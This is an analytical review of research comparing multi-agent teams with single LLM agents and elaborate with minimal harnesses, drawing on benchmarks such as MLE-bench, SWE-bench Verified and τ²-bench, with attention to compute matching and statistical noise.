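*PACE* also reports a debate experiment with the small model Llama-3.1-8B. Five copies of the model debated multiple-choice questions for three rounds and scored 56.7%. A vote among 16 independent answers scored 58.1% and used about 30% fewer tokens. The difference in accuracy is within the margin of error. However, compared with five independent answers, debate raised the share of questions on which all five copies gave the same wrong answer from 2.4% to 16.4%.

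In the control condition, the agents received messages about unrelated questions instead of their peers' answers. They still scored 55.0%, so the content of the discussion apparently contributed little.

Another experiment in *PACE* gave each agent a different part of the evidence, so that they had information to share. The debating agents chose the right candidate out of four 18.2% of the time, while a single call to the same model with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time. Each agent's evidence favoured a wrong candidate, and the agents rarely shared everything that only they knew.

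### Did the teams have more compute?

Kim and colleagues write that they matched the maximum number of iterations and the reasoning tokens, which averaged 4,800 per trial. But their settings seem to have allowed the teams more iterations. A single agent could take at most 10, while three sub-agents in a centralised team could each take three in each of five rounds, or 45 in total, without counting the orchestrator. In practice, the single agent averaged 7.2 turns and the centralised team 27.7. The two had nearly the same overall success rate, but the centralised team had only a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which implies that it used about three times as many tokens.

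This affects the gains more than the losses. *PACE* proposes crediting a team with a gain only when the baseline used at least as many resources as the team. To rule a gain out, a baseline that used no more resources than the team is enough. By this standard, PlanCraft is good evidence against teams, since they lost despite taking more turns. The gain on Finance-Agent is harder to interpret because a team that takes four times as many turns can search more filings. The benefit may have come partly from access to more information rather than from dividing the work. A single agent with 45 iterations would have been a useful comparison.

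The choice of baseline changes many other results. *PACE* examined 516 team configurations from nine published studies. For five of the studies, it could compare the same team with both a single answer and repeated independent answers, usually combined by a vote. The team beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those it did not beat the repeated answers.

In one of those studies, by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote among five answers 74.7%. The vote used the answers the agents gave before debating, so it needed less computation than the debate. The extra answers produced the gain over a single answer, and the discussion removed some of it. Someone who compared debate only with a single answer would have wrongly credited the discussion with a gain of 4.5 points.

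Across eight of the nine studies, the teams scored an average of 4.2 points below baselines that had several attempts or a matched budget. They tied or trailed those baselines in 74% of the comparisons. The nine studies are not a random sample, since six are sceptical audits of multi-agent systems. The deficit was smaller for reasoning models (2.8 points) than for models trained only to follow instructions (5.3 points), so these results don't suggest that teams do worse with models that reason better. But the comparisons come from different studies and tasks, so this is weak evidence either way.

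The difference between teams and a single agent can almost disappear when researchers match compute closely. Tran and Kiela matched thinking tokens on questions that require several linked facts, and *PACE* calculates that their teams averaged 0.7 points below the single agent. One of those "teams" was a single line of work carried out in several calls, and without it the others averaged 0.2 points above the single agent.

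### How firm is the threshold?

Kim and colleagues call capability saturation their most robust finding, but their statistics support it less strongly than that description suggests. The 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, and results within a benchmark tend to resemble each other. When Kim and colleagues adjusted for this, the coefficient for the single agent's success rate remained significant (p = 0.004). That coefficient is positive, which only means that teams also do well where a single agent does well. The product term, which produces the threshold, was no longer significant (p = 0.105).

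A related term did remain significant (p = 0.030), which implies that the architectures that amplify errors most do relatively worse where a single agent is strong. So there is some support for a decline, but little for a particular crossing point. The 45% comes from the estimated effect of the number of agents, which could be positive or negative.

The 45% threshold also fits some benchmarks poorly. On WorkBench, single agents averaged well above 45%, but the decentralised team still gained 3.5 points. On Terminal-Bench, single agents averaged well below 45%, but three of the four kinds of team did worse than the single agents. Finance-Agent and PlanCraft fit the threshold, but the large differences in their structure explain their results at least as well as the single-agent scores do.

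Models from different families can gain different amounts from working in teams, even when their general capability scores are the same, as they are for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. On BrowseComp-Plus, the best team beat a single agent by 3 points with GPT-5.2 and by 14 with Gemini 3 Pro, whose single agent scored 9 points lower than GPT-5.2's. The general capability score is also a poor guide to how well a model works as an agent. GPT-5 nano has a higher score than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but as single agents on SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 nano fixed 5% of the bugs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 75%.

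The 94% figure comes from 16 pairings that were among the 260 configurations used in the final fit, so it is not an independent test. Each score is based on only 20 tasks, so the margin of error is typically 20 points either way. The check also compares the single agent with the best of four teams, which gives the teams four chances to beat it by luck. The rule is right in 13 of the 16 pairings if the check uses the average of the four teams instead. All three misses are on Terminal-Bench, where the rule predicted gains that did not appear.

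Noise can even create a threshold from nothing. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, explain how. If the single agent has an unlucky run, its score falls and the apparent gain rises, so low baselines go with large gains even if the true gain is the same everywhere. Let β be the true slope of the gain against the single agent's ability, and λ the share of the variation in baseline scores that reflects real differences. If the luck of the two set-ups is unrelated, the measured slope approaches

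λβ − (1 − λ).

With β = 0 and λ = 0.8, the measured slope is −0.2, so the gain would appear to fall by 2 points for every 10-point rise in the baseline.

This artefact is probably too small to explain the whole pattern in the 16 pairings. The average team's gain falls by about 4.8 points for every 10-point rise in the single agent's score, and with samples of 20 tasks the artefact would account for about 2 of those points. On SWE-bench Verified, the average team beat the single agent for the three models that scored 40% or less alone, and lost to it for the five that scored 50% or more. This comparison is better evidence than the threshold itself that gains fade as models improve, because the tasks stay the same and only the model changes.

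### A test with agents that serve customers

In all six of these benchmarks, agents receive a task and complete it without interacting with a user. In October 2026, Yang and Shi tested the threshold on customer service, using the benchmark τ²-bench. An agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company and has to follow a written policy. The customer reveals information gradually, and phone company customers also have to carry out steps on a device. The score depends mainly on whether the database or device ends up in the right state.

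The team consisted of an orchestrator that planned and talked to the customer, a database agent that made all the tool calls, and a policy advisor that answered questions about the rules. Yang and Shi capped the team's output tokens at four times what the single agent used in a fairly long conversation. They ran about 7,950 conversations with six models and registered their plan in advance.

Thirteen pairings of a model with a type of business passed the basic technical checks. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of them and about the same in the other. Across the 12 pairings in the main analysis, the team scored an average of 28 points lower than the single agent. The rule correctly predicted the team's losses where the single agent scored above 45%, but assuming that a single agent always wins would have predicted them too. The single agent scored clearly below 45% in only two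 pairings, both at the phone company. The rule predicted that the team would do better in those two, but GPT-5 nano scored 32.7% as a single agent and 19.3% as a team, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 34.0% and 12.0%.

Many of the team's failures came from running out of tokens. When Yang and Shi removed the limit, the team with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite matched the single agent but used 5.5 times as many tokens. The team with GPT-5 nano remained 10 points behind.

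The team also had a serious design fault. The orchestrator did not have access to the tool descriptions, so it sometimes ordered actions that did not exist. The database agent executed only 25% of the orchestrator's data-changing instructions exactly as written. Giving the orchestrator the descriptions raised this to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not rerun the full experiment with this fix. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this team than against teams in general.

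To test whether planning itself was at fault, a single agent was given the team's routine of planning and reviewing each step, with the same token limit. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on the phone company tasks, this agent scored 36.0%, close to the plain single agent's 34.0% and far above the team's 12.0%. So the team's lower score came from dividing the work, or from hiding the tool descriptions from the agent that planned it.

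Yang and Shi could not tell whether the team's gain declines with capability. To avoid the artefact, they measured each model's capability on the other two types of business. The estimated slope was −0.41, but the 95% interval ran from −1.51 to +0.68, which is consistent with a steep decline, no decline or an increase. Changing the model that simulated the customer also changed GPT-5 nano's result at the airline from a tie to a 10-point gain for the team.

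### When one context is not enough

The information bound favours a single agent only if that agent uses its whole context well, so teams are most likely to help on very long tasks. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models the chance of failure at each step of a task as depending on how much context the agent must attend to and how much it can think. Splitting a task gives each agent less to read, but information can get lost when one agent hands over to another. The paper also cites a proof that a team's relative advantage can grow without limit as tasks get deeper, under assumptions that differ from those of Tran and Kiela.

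It also cites a system that completed a million-step task without an error by giving each step to a separate call. If a single agent doing the same task had the same risk of a fatal error at every step, that risk would have to be below about one in 1.4 million for the agent to have an even chance of finishing. Better models can complete longer tasks alone, so a team's advantage on a task of fixed length should eventually shrink. The same models might still need a team for a task many times longer.

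## Machine learning engineering with elaborate and minimal harnesses

Machine learning engineering is a good test of whether a single agent can manage a long task. An engineer explores a dataset, writes a program that trains a predictive model on it, waits for the result and tries again, often for a day or more. Developers have built elaborate harnesses with search trees, memories and teams of agents to steer AI models through this work. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested which parts of these harnesses still help.

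Their main benchmark was MLE-bench (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), a set of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. An agent receives the competition's description and data, works for up to 24 hours and submits a file of predictions. Software then scores the file, compares the score with the human leaderboard and awards medals by Kaggle's rules. A bronze medal requires a place in the top 10% in a competition with at least 1,000 teams, or the top 40% in one with fewer than 250. The main measure is the medal rate, the share of attempts that earn any medal.

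In 2024 the more elaborate harness performed better. With GPT-4o, AIDE, which runs a tree search over candidate programs, had a medal rate of 8.7%, while two general-purpose agents with tools had rates of 4.4% and 0.8%. Those agents tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, while AIDE kept prompting the model for improvements, so part of AIDE's lead may have come just from keeping the model working. Replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview inside AIDE raised the rate to 16.9%.

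Later records are weak evidence about the effect of harnesses because the models changed too. *MLEvolve* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports a medal rate of 65.3% for its harness, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the model.

### Letting the model use the computer

Brilliantov and colleagues kept the model, hardware and time limit the same and changed the harness one step at a time. Unless stated otherwise, they used GLM 5.2, a strong Chinese model with downloadable weights.

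In the simplest set-up, a chat model reads the task and an automatic summary of the data, then writes a complete program. The harness runs the program and, if it fails, sends the error message back to the model so it can try again. In the next set-up, the model works as a coding agent that can open the data files, run commands and test small pieces of code before it starts a full training run. Both set-ups have a six-hour limit.

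This step had the largest effect in the study. The strongest models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, improved greatly, and the much smaller Gemma 4 31B also improved. Brilliantov and colleagues plot the gap but give no figures, so readers can't compare it exactly with the later steps. The gain comes mostly, but not entirely, from access. The chat model already gets a summary and error messages, and the agent also gets some advice on how to work, such as making small trial runs first.

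Faults in the benchmark may have enlarged the gap. This comparison used 29 competitions in their original form, and in three of them the files given to the agent reveal the answers. An agent that browses the files could find the answers, while a chat model is given only a summary. This could raise the agent's medal rate by up to 10 points, but the true effect was probably smaller. After Brilliantov and colleagues repaired the faulty competitions and added one more, their best set-up scored 62.5%, up from 59.4%.

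### Search rules, one long session and teams

A single six-hour agent session with GLM 5.2 earned a medal 36.8% of the time (95% interval 35.5% to 38.2%). Brilliantov and colleagues then filled 24 hours with such sessions and used a rule to decide which earlier solution each session should build on. It could start afresh every time, continue from the latest solution, continue from the best one, or use a formula called UCB1 that balances good solutions against neglected ones. With N solutions so far, UCB1 gives each solution n the value

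R(n) = q(n) + 0.75 √(ln(N + 1) / (c(n) + 1)),

where q(n) is the rank of the best score reached from n, scaled from 0 to 1, and c(n) is the number of sessions that have already built on it directly. Suppose there are six solutions. One with q = 1 that three sessions have used gets 1.52, and an unused one with q = 0.6 gets 1.65, so the next session builds on the unused one.

The last single-agent set-up, which Brilliantov and colleagues call Malena, has no outer search. It runs as one session that lasts the full 24 hours. Whenever the model stops, the harness prompts it to continue and gives the time remaining. The model has tools to register a submission, check the time and hardware, and run jobs in the background.

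They then tried three ways of adding agents to Malena, on 14 harder competitions. The table shows medal rates and the difference from plain Malena on the same competitions. The rates for the four search rules are calculated from the published differences.

| Set-up | Competitions | Medal rate | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sessions | 29 | 47.5% | −11.9 (−18.6 to −5.6) |
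| Build on the latest solution | 29 | 51.7% | −7.7 (−14.8 to −1.1) |
| Build on the best solution | 29 | 52.8% | −6.6 (−12.8 to −0.5) |
| UCB1 | 29 | 52.8% | −6.6 (−12.9 to −0.4) |
| Malena | 29 | 59.4% | |
| Malena | 14 | 55.7% | |
| Malena, encouraged to delegate to sub-agents | 14 | 45.2% | −10.5 (−22.0 to 1.0) |
| Three Malena sessions in parallel | 14 | 52.4% | −3.3 (−14.9 to 8.2) |
| Three parallel sessions that exchange messages | 14 | 33.3% | −22.4 (−33.7 to −10.8) |

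Extra time helped much more than the choice of search rule. Going from one session to 24 hours of sessions added 11 to 16 points, but no rule was significantly better than another. The largest difference, between UCB1 and independent sessions, was 5.3 points (−1.1 to 11.8). However, a 24-hour run may include only a few six-hour sessions, which would give the search rule few chances to affect the result.

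Malena's lead over the search rules may be partly due to its tools, which the six-hour sessions lacked. Without the background jobs and the tool for checking time and hardware, its medal rate fell by 8.9 points (1.7 to 15.9) to 50.6%, about the same as the searches. Removing only the background jobs did no harm, so the model apparently needed just the ability to check the time and hardware. Automatic reminders of the elapsed time lowered the medal rate by 10.6 points (3.7 to 17.9), perhaps because they interrupted the model's work.

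Among the team setups, only the sessions that exchanged messages did significantly worse than plain Malena. About two-thirds of their deficit came from submitting a solution that wasn't the run's best. If the harness had always picked the best one, they would have scored 53.0% against Malena's 60.4%. Delegation scored lower than plain Malena in the table, but the interval for the difference includes zero, and in a 12-hour test with time reminders it scored 4.0 points higher (−6.0 to 14.4). The parallel sessions also had to share one machine.

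A bundle of six aids, including the clock, a search tool for pretrained models and advice on checking results, raised the medal rate of the six-hour sessions from 36.8% to 41.8%, a gain of 5.0 points (1.5 to 8.4). The bundle combines access and procedure, so we can't tell which of them helped. Brilliantov and colleagues conclude that nothing they added to a coding agent helped significantly, which is true of Malena but too strong for the six-hour sessions.

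The lack of a significant gain for Malena doesn't rule out a modest one. At 24 hours, the researchers had the resources for only three or four runs per competition. Their intervals also account only for random variation between runs, not for the choice of competitions.

### Four published harnesses

These were simple versions of search and teamwork, so Brilliantov and colleagues also ran four published harnesses on all 30 competitions, with the faulty ones repaired. MLEvolve searches a tree of programs, which it writes by calling a chat model, and can combine ideas from several branches. Arbor keeps a tree of ideas and sends agents to test them. In AiScientist, one agent directs sub-agents and keeps its records in files. ScienceFlow runs exploratory workers, sometimes in parallel.

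Du and colleagues found that removing either MLEvolve's search method or its memory lowered its medal rate on 22 easier competitions from 81.8% to 68.2%, a loss of three competitions. This compares MLEvolve only with weakened versions of itself, so it doesn't show whether MLEvolve would beat a plain coding agent. The table gives the medal rates that Brilliantov and colleagues found with the same models.

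| Underlying model | Malena | Arbor | AiScientist | MLEvolve | ScienceFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.2% | 50.0% | not run |
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5% | 45.8% | 47.1% | 39.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4% | 50.0% | 45.6% | 26.7% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8% | not run | 20.0% | 22.2% | not run |

With GLM 5.2, Malena beat the runner-up by 15.4 points (8.7 to 21.9). With Kimi K3 it tied with Arbor, and with DeepSeek V4 Flash it trailed Arbor, but not significantly.

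Gemma, the weakest model, was the exception. With it, MLEvolve led Malena by 4.4 points in medal rate, but the interval for that lead (−1.1 to 10.0) includes zero. MLEvolve also beat 42.9% of human competitors, compared with 32.4% for Malena, a significant difference of 10.5 points (6.4 to 14.7).

So MLEvolve helped the weakest model and lowered the scores of the stronger ones, which a ceiling on scores can't explain. But its deficit did not grow steadily with model strength. It was 23.3 points with GLM 5.2 and only 10.0 with Kimi K3. With Kimi K3, MLEvolve produced a medal-winning submission almost as often as Malena (63.3% of runs against 65.6%), but it was worse at choosing which submission to enter.

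A difference in knowledge may also explain the exception. The published version of MLEvolve includes a hand-made list of suitable models for each type of task. A strong language model could probably produce most of that list without help, but Gemma might not be able to.

Brilliantov and colleagues built Malena, so they might have tuned it more carefully than the other harnesses. To guard against this, they fixed bugs in the other harnesses and tested alternative settings. On ten competitions with DeepSeek V4 Flash, MLEvolve won no medals at maximum reasoning effort and had a 25% medal rate at medium effort, because shorter reasoning let it complete more than three times as many search steps. The researchers used medium effort for DeepSeek V4 Flash and kept the maximum for the other models, where they considered it suitable.

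The comparison matched time and hardware but not the cost of running the model. With GLM 5.2, model usage cost about $12 for a Malena run and about $2 for an AiScientist run, mainly because in one long session the model processes the whole history again at every turn. A day on the graphics processor cost $24 to $85, more than the model usage in either run.

*Frontis-MA1* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a small advantage for an elaborate harness that drafts, improves, repairs and recombines programs in an evolutionary search. On the 22 easiest competitions, the harness beat a general coding agent, either Claude Code or Codex, with each of four underlying models. It led by 3.0 to 7.6 points, and one competition is worth 4.5. With GLM 5.2, it won slightly more medals than the general agent but beat a smaller share of human competitors, 71% against 79%.

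### The same comparison on scientific problems

Kaggle competitions are public and many of their winning solutions are online, so models may have learned them in training. Brilliantov and colleagues compared Malena's code with 1,350 public solutions and found no sign of copying. They also tested three of the harnesses on newer problems.

*NatureBench* (2026) has 90 tasks from papers in *Nature* and related journals. The agent gets a paper's data but not its method, and tries to match or beat the published result. Brilliantov and colleagues used 40 of the tasks and counted a task as a success if the agent improved on the paper's score by more than 10%.

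| Underlying model | Malena | AiScientist | MLEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 21.7% (15.0 to 27.5) | 17.5% (12.5 to 22.5) | 10.8% (7.5 to 15.0) |
| Kimi K3 | 26.7% (20.0 to 32.5) | 27.1% (20.0 to 35.0) | 11.7% (7.5 to 15.0) |

Malena and AiScientist did about equally well. MLEvolve did worse, but the rules put it at a disadvantage. An agent could submit work for grading any number of times, and only its best score counted. MLEvolve submitted work 8 times in its median run, compared with 16 for Malena and 18 for AiScientist.

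According to *NatureBench*, agents mostly fail because they choose the wrong method or lack the compute budget, and seldom because they misunderstand the task. A search procedure can correct a wrong choice only if the model proposes a better method at some point.

### Did training replace the workflow?

Brilliantov and colleagues hypothesize that "post-training ate the harness", meaning that models have learned the workflow that developers used to build by hand. During post-training, developers now have models work inside coding agents and reward them for planning, running and debugging code over many turns.

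Malena's transcripts fit the account. In a competition to identify individual whales from photographs of their tails, GLM 5.2 settled on a two-stage design within the first 17 of 80 recorded checkpoints. It spent the rest of the run improving parts of that design, with larger images, different image models and a better test for whales it had not seen. The harness did not set when to switch from exploring to refining, whereas MLEvolve switches on a fixed schedule.

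Transcripts can't show where the skill came from, but comparing the preview and final releases of DeepSeek V4 provides some evidence. Brilliantov and colleagues say that the releases have comparable base models, but that the final ones had much more training as coding agents. Moving from chat to a coding agent clearly helped the final releases but barely helped the previews. If the versions know about the same amount, training in tool use made the difference. The releases may differ in other ways, though, and the paper's list of model files seems to swap the preview and final labels of the smaller model, Flash.

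The DeepSeek result also shows why it is too simple to say that gains from scaffolding fade as models improve. Instruction tuning made a step-by-step prompt nearly useless for Qwen2.5-Coder, while agent training seems to have made computer access more useful for DeepSeek. The same training could therefore shrink the gain from prescribed procedures and increase the gain from computer access.

*Frontis-MA1* gives a more direct measure of what training can do. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model, on machine learning tasks, using the results of running its programs as feedback. In the same harness, its medal rate rose from 39.4% to 60.6%. The training may have taught the model both which methods tend to work and how to carry them out, and the gain doesn't show how much each contributed. The trained model still benefited from a better harness. Its medal rate rose to 71.2%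 in an enhanced version with advice drawn from other competitions and a parallel search.

### The bitter lesson

Brilliantov and colleagues compare their findings with Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton expects general methods to win because computation keeps getting cheaper, and thinks building in human knowledge helps mainly while computation is scarce. Brilliantov and colleagues treat a plain coding agent with a better model as the general method, and search trees and planner agents as the built-in human knowledge.

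The parallel with the bitter lesson is only partial, because search is one of the general methods that the lesson favours, and here the harnesses built around search did worse than a model that had learned to direct its own search. Sutton's argument is also about what happens as computation grows, while this study changed the models and kept the time at 24 hours. A closer test would run both kinds of harness for much longer. MLEvolve was the slowest to level off, so it might gain more from the extra time.

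Longer runs would also strain Malena's memory more. GLM 5.2 can hold a million tokens in its context, enough for most of a day's work. When Brilliantov and colleagues capped it at 64,000 tokens on ten competitions, the software had to summarise the session an average of 9.5 times per run. The medal rate was 50.0% (35.2% to 64.8%) with the cap and 57.5% (42.2% to 71.5%) without it. These intervals are too wide to tell whether the cap did a lot of harm or none. Gemma's limit is 256,000 tokens, so its smaller context might explain some of its trouble with long sessions.

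Gemma and the stronger models differ in size, knowledge and context length as well as in agent training, so comparing them can't show which of these makes a workflow unnecessary. Researchers could test this better by training one copy of a base model on coding-agent sessions and another on an equal amount of machine learning text and finished programs, then running both in a plain session and in an elaborate harness, with the same file access in each. The harness's advantage should shrink mainly for the copy trained on sessions if agent training replaces the workflow, and for both copies if knowledge does. *Frontis-MA1* covers part of this experiment, since it tested a trained and an untrained model in a harness, but it tested neither in a plain session.

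## Coding agents: the same model in different harnesses

Malena, the one-session harness from the Kaggle study, gave a coding agent little more than a shell, a clock and a prompt to keep going. Companies also sell finished coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Researchers can run other companies' models inside these agents, so they can test one model in several harnesses and compare the scores. If stronger models need less help from the harness, those scores should move closer together as models improve.

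The usual benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues (mostly bug reports) from open-source Python projects. The agent gets the issue and a copy of the code from before the issue was fixed. It typically reproduces the bug, reads the relevant files, edits them and runs the project's tests. Its fix counts as correct if the edited code passes a set of hidden tests.

Guo and colleagues collected published scores on this benchmark. Scores with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness, while those with Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 (2025) range from 73.2% to 77.6%. The spread falls from 20.0 points to 4.4. It also falls in log-odds, from 0.83 to 0.24, so the ceiling on scores does not explain the decline.

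Published scores are still weak evidence. The gap between the best and worst scores tends to widen with the number of entries, so a popular model can show a wide range just because many developers tried it. Developers also choose which results to publish, and by 2025 they had probably copied the better ideas from each other's harnesses. The SWE-bench leaderboard mixes simple loops with systems that generate several solutions and review them, so part of any gap may come from extra computation. The scores in a range may also come from different models. The second range combines two models, and Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

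### Comparing a harness swap with a rerun

Scores also vary by chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a study in which ten reruns of one unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified gave scores up to 6 points apart. Chance alone could therefore account for the whole range of Opus's scores, but not of Sonnet's.

Liu and Han, at Shandong University, ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged. The simplest harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a shell and never shortens the session history. Claude Code and OpenCode add long instructions, separate tools for searching and editing files, and automatic summaries when the history gets long. All three let the model read, change and run the code, so the study mainly compares procedures rather than access to the code.

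Four of the models worked on 447 tasks, which excluded the 45 hardest. The table shows how many they solved, averaged if there was more than one run, and the gap between the best and worst harness, calculated from those figures.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.7% | 70.9% | 66.6% | 4.3 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.2% | 79.3% | 70.1% | 9.2 | 0.49 |
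| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83.4% | 81.8% | 83.6% | 1.8 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 95.1% | 93.1% | 93.4% | 2.0 | 0.36 |

The gap between the harnesses is narrower in points for the two stronger models, but it shows no clear trend in log-odds because Opus 5.5 failed 27 tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 19 in Claude Code, a fairly large relative difference. However, a difference of eight tasks is too small to rely on, and Claude Code's lead was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

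The widest gap, for Qwen3.8-27B, seems to come partly from one flaw in OpenCode. Each harness limits the length of a single response. Claude Code prompted Qwen to continue when it hit the limit, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended this way, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased OpenCode's successes from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, an increase just short of statistical significance.

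All seven models also tried the 45 hardest tasks, where a harness might matter most. No harness led consistently. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 27 tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20, an average gap of 14 percentage points. With Opus 5.5, the three harnesses were less than 4 points apart. The gap on these tasks was therefore wider for the weaker of these two models. On the 447 easier tasks, however, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent were within 2 points of each other with DeepSeek.

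Switching the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of the hard tasks, from success to failure or the reverse, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Switching the model changed 26%. But with only 45 tasks, the study would detect a true 13-point difference between two harnesses about half the time, so it can't rule out moderate effects on hard tasks.

A single run can also suggest a difference between harnesses that further runs don't support. In the first run on the 447 tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a difference that would have been significant on its own. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

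Two smaller experiments bear more directly on whether better models need less scaffolding. Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code, then the shell, and then replaced the whole harness with a release from a year earlier. After each change, the number of tasks Claude Opus 5 solved on the hard set was within one of its usual total. The model apparently had several ways to do the same work and didn't depend on any one of them.

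In the other experiment, they switched off Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's reasoning. Its score on the hard tasks dropped by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose slightly in Claude Code and OpenCode. The drop amounts to only five tasks, but the more elaborate harnesses may have supplied some of the structure that the model's reasoning normally provides, as the idea of absorption would predict.

The harness often had a clearer effect on cost than on tasks solved. With GLM-5.3-Flash, an attempt in the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as in the cheapest, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with about 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But mini-SWE-agent is not always cheaper. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in it and 104 in Claude Code, and the longer history added more cost than the shorter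 instructions saved.

HarnessTax, a Berkeley study, found much the same with seven models in Claude Code, Codex and Pi, a minimal harness with four tools. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) reports that the choice of harness moved success rates by only a few points. None of the study's 42 comparisons showed a significant difference in quality, according to the investor Tunguz (2026, *The Harness Margin Opportunity*). But the study used only 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, so it could easily have missed a difference of several points.

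### A company's own harness on private code

A company can tune its model and harness together, so its model might perform better in that harness than in a general-purpose one. Arjmandi (2026) tested this in *Harness or Model?* on tasks that the models were very unlikely to have seen in training. Most came from the private code of Arjmandi's company, and the rest were programming-contest problems published after the models' stated training cutoffs.

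Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's harness and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's. Both also ran in deepagents, a harness that works with any company's models. Each model tried 80 tasks twice in each of its two harnesses.

| Model | Tasks | Company's harness | Neutral harness | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | All 80 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.3 (−10.0 to 7.5) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 from company code | 37.7% | 46.7% | −9.0 (−17.2 to −0.8) |
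| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 from contests | 84.2% | 60.5% | +23.7 (2.6 to 44.7) |
| GPT-5.5 | All 80 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.3 (−4.4 to 6.9) |
| GPT-5.5 | 61 from company code | 41.8% | 40.2% | +1.6 (−5.7 to 9.0) |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 from contests | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Neither company's harness had a clear advantage on average. For Opus, however, the average of about −1 point combines a loss on company code with a large gain on contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, so the pattern needs a new test. If the pattern holds up, two harnesses can look equivalent on a benchmark because it mixes tasks that favour each one.

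The 80 tasks were not a random sample either. They included all 24 tasks on which the two companies' agents had different results in an earlier run of all 256. Such tasks are probably close to the limit of what the models can do, where a harness is most likely to change the result.

The scoring rule also mattered. Arjmandi stopped every run after 20 minutes and graded whatever the agent had written by then. With Opus, the neutral harness hit this limit in 32 of its 160 runs, while Anthropic's harness hit it in one. Eleven of the 32 unfinished runs had produced a working fix. If those 11 had counted as failures, the neutral harness would have scored about 43%, about 6 points below Anthropic's. A user who needs the agent to finish by a deadline could benefit from Anthropic's harness even though its fixes were no better on average.

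Arjmandi's two models are both strong, so their results can't show whether the harness's effect changes as models improve. Weaker models in the study ran only in the neutral harness.

### Thirty-five releases with one model

If harness engineering raises scores, later versions of a harness should score higher than earlier ones with the same model. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding agent made for the Qwen models, with the same model and the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified each time.

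The success rate did not improve significantly across the releases, and some early versions did better than later ones. Later versions used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. Lower quality was most often associated with changes to how the harness manages context or communicates with the model.

The later development may still have been worthwhile. Releases with more new features tended to have somewhat higher success rates (correlation 0.44), though they also used more tokens. Many changes to a commercial agent concern security or extensions, which a bug-fixing benchmark does not measure. The study also starts from a working release, so it shows that further development added little but does not test whether the model needed the first version.

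### Do weaker models gain more from their own harness?

The finance software company Ramp compared models in their native harnesses and in a generic one that offers only a shell. The blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) plots the performance differences against the models' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability. Across 13 models, weaker ones tended to lose more performance when moved to the generic harness.

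The table lists the three models with the largest losses and the three with the smallest, ordered by general capability. The gain is the native score minus the generic score.

| Model | Index | Generic harness | Native harness | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 42.6% | 52.4% | 9.8 | 0.39 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 55.4% | 64.4% | 9.0 | 0.38 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 0.8 | 0.03 |
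| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 60.6% | 70.4% | 9.8 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 71.2% | 67.8% | −3.4 | −0.16 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.0% | 73.4% | 0.4 | 0.02 |

The ceiling can't explain this pattern, because every score is between 42% and 74%. But the trend is uncertain (p = 0.051), and the index accounts for only about 30% of the variation between models. Muse Wonder and GPT-6.1 Terra have almost the same index, yet one gained 0.8 points and the other 9.8.

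The trend also mixes the strength of the models with the quality of their harnesses. Both OpenAI models in the table gained almost 10 points, while both Anthropic models gained nothing or nearly nothing. Perhaps OpenAI's harness suits its models better, or its models rely more on tools used in their training. Of the two OpenAI models, Terra is much stronger than Luna but gained just as much, so their results don't support the idea that gains shrink as models improve. A better test would compare several models of different strengths from each company.

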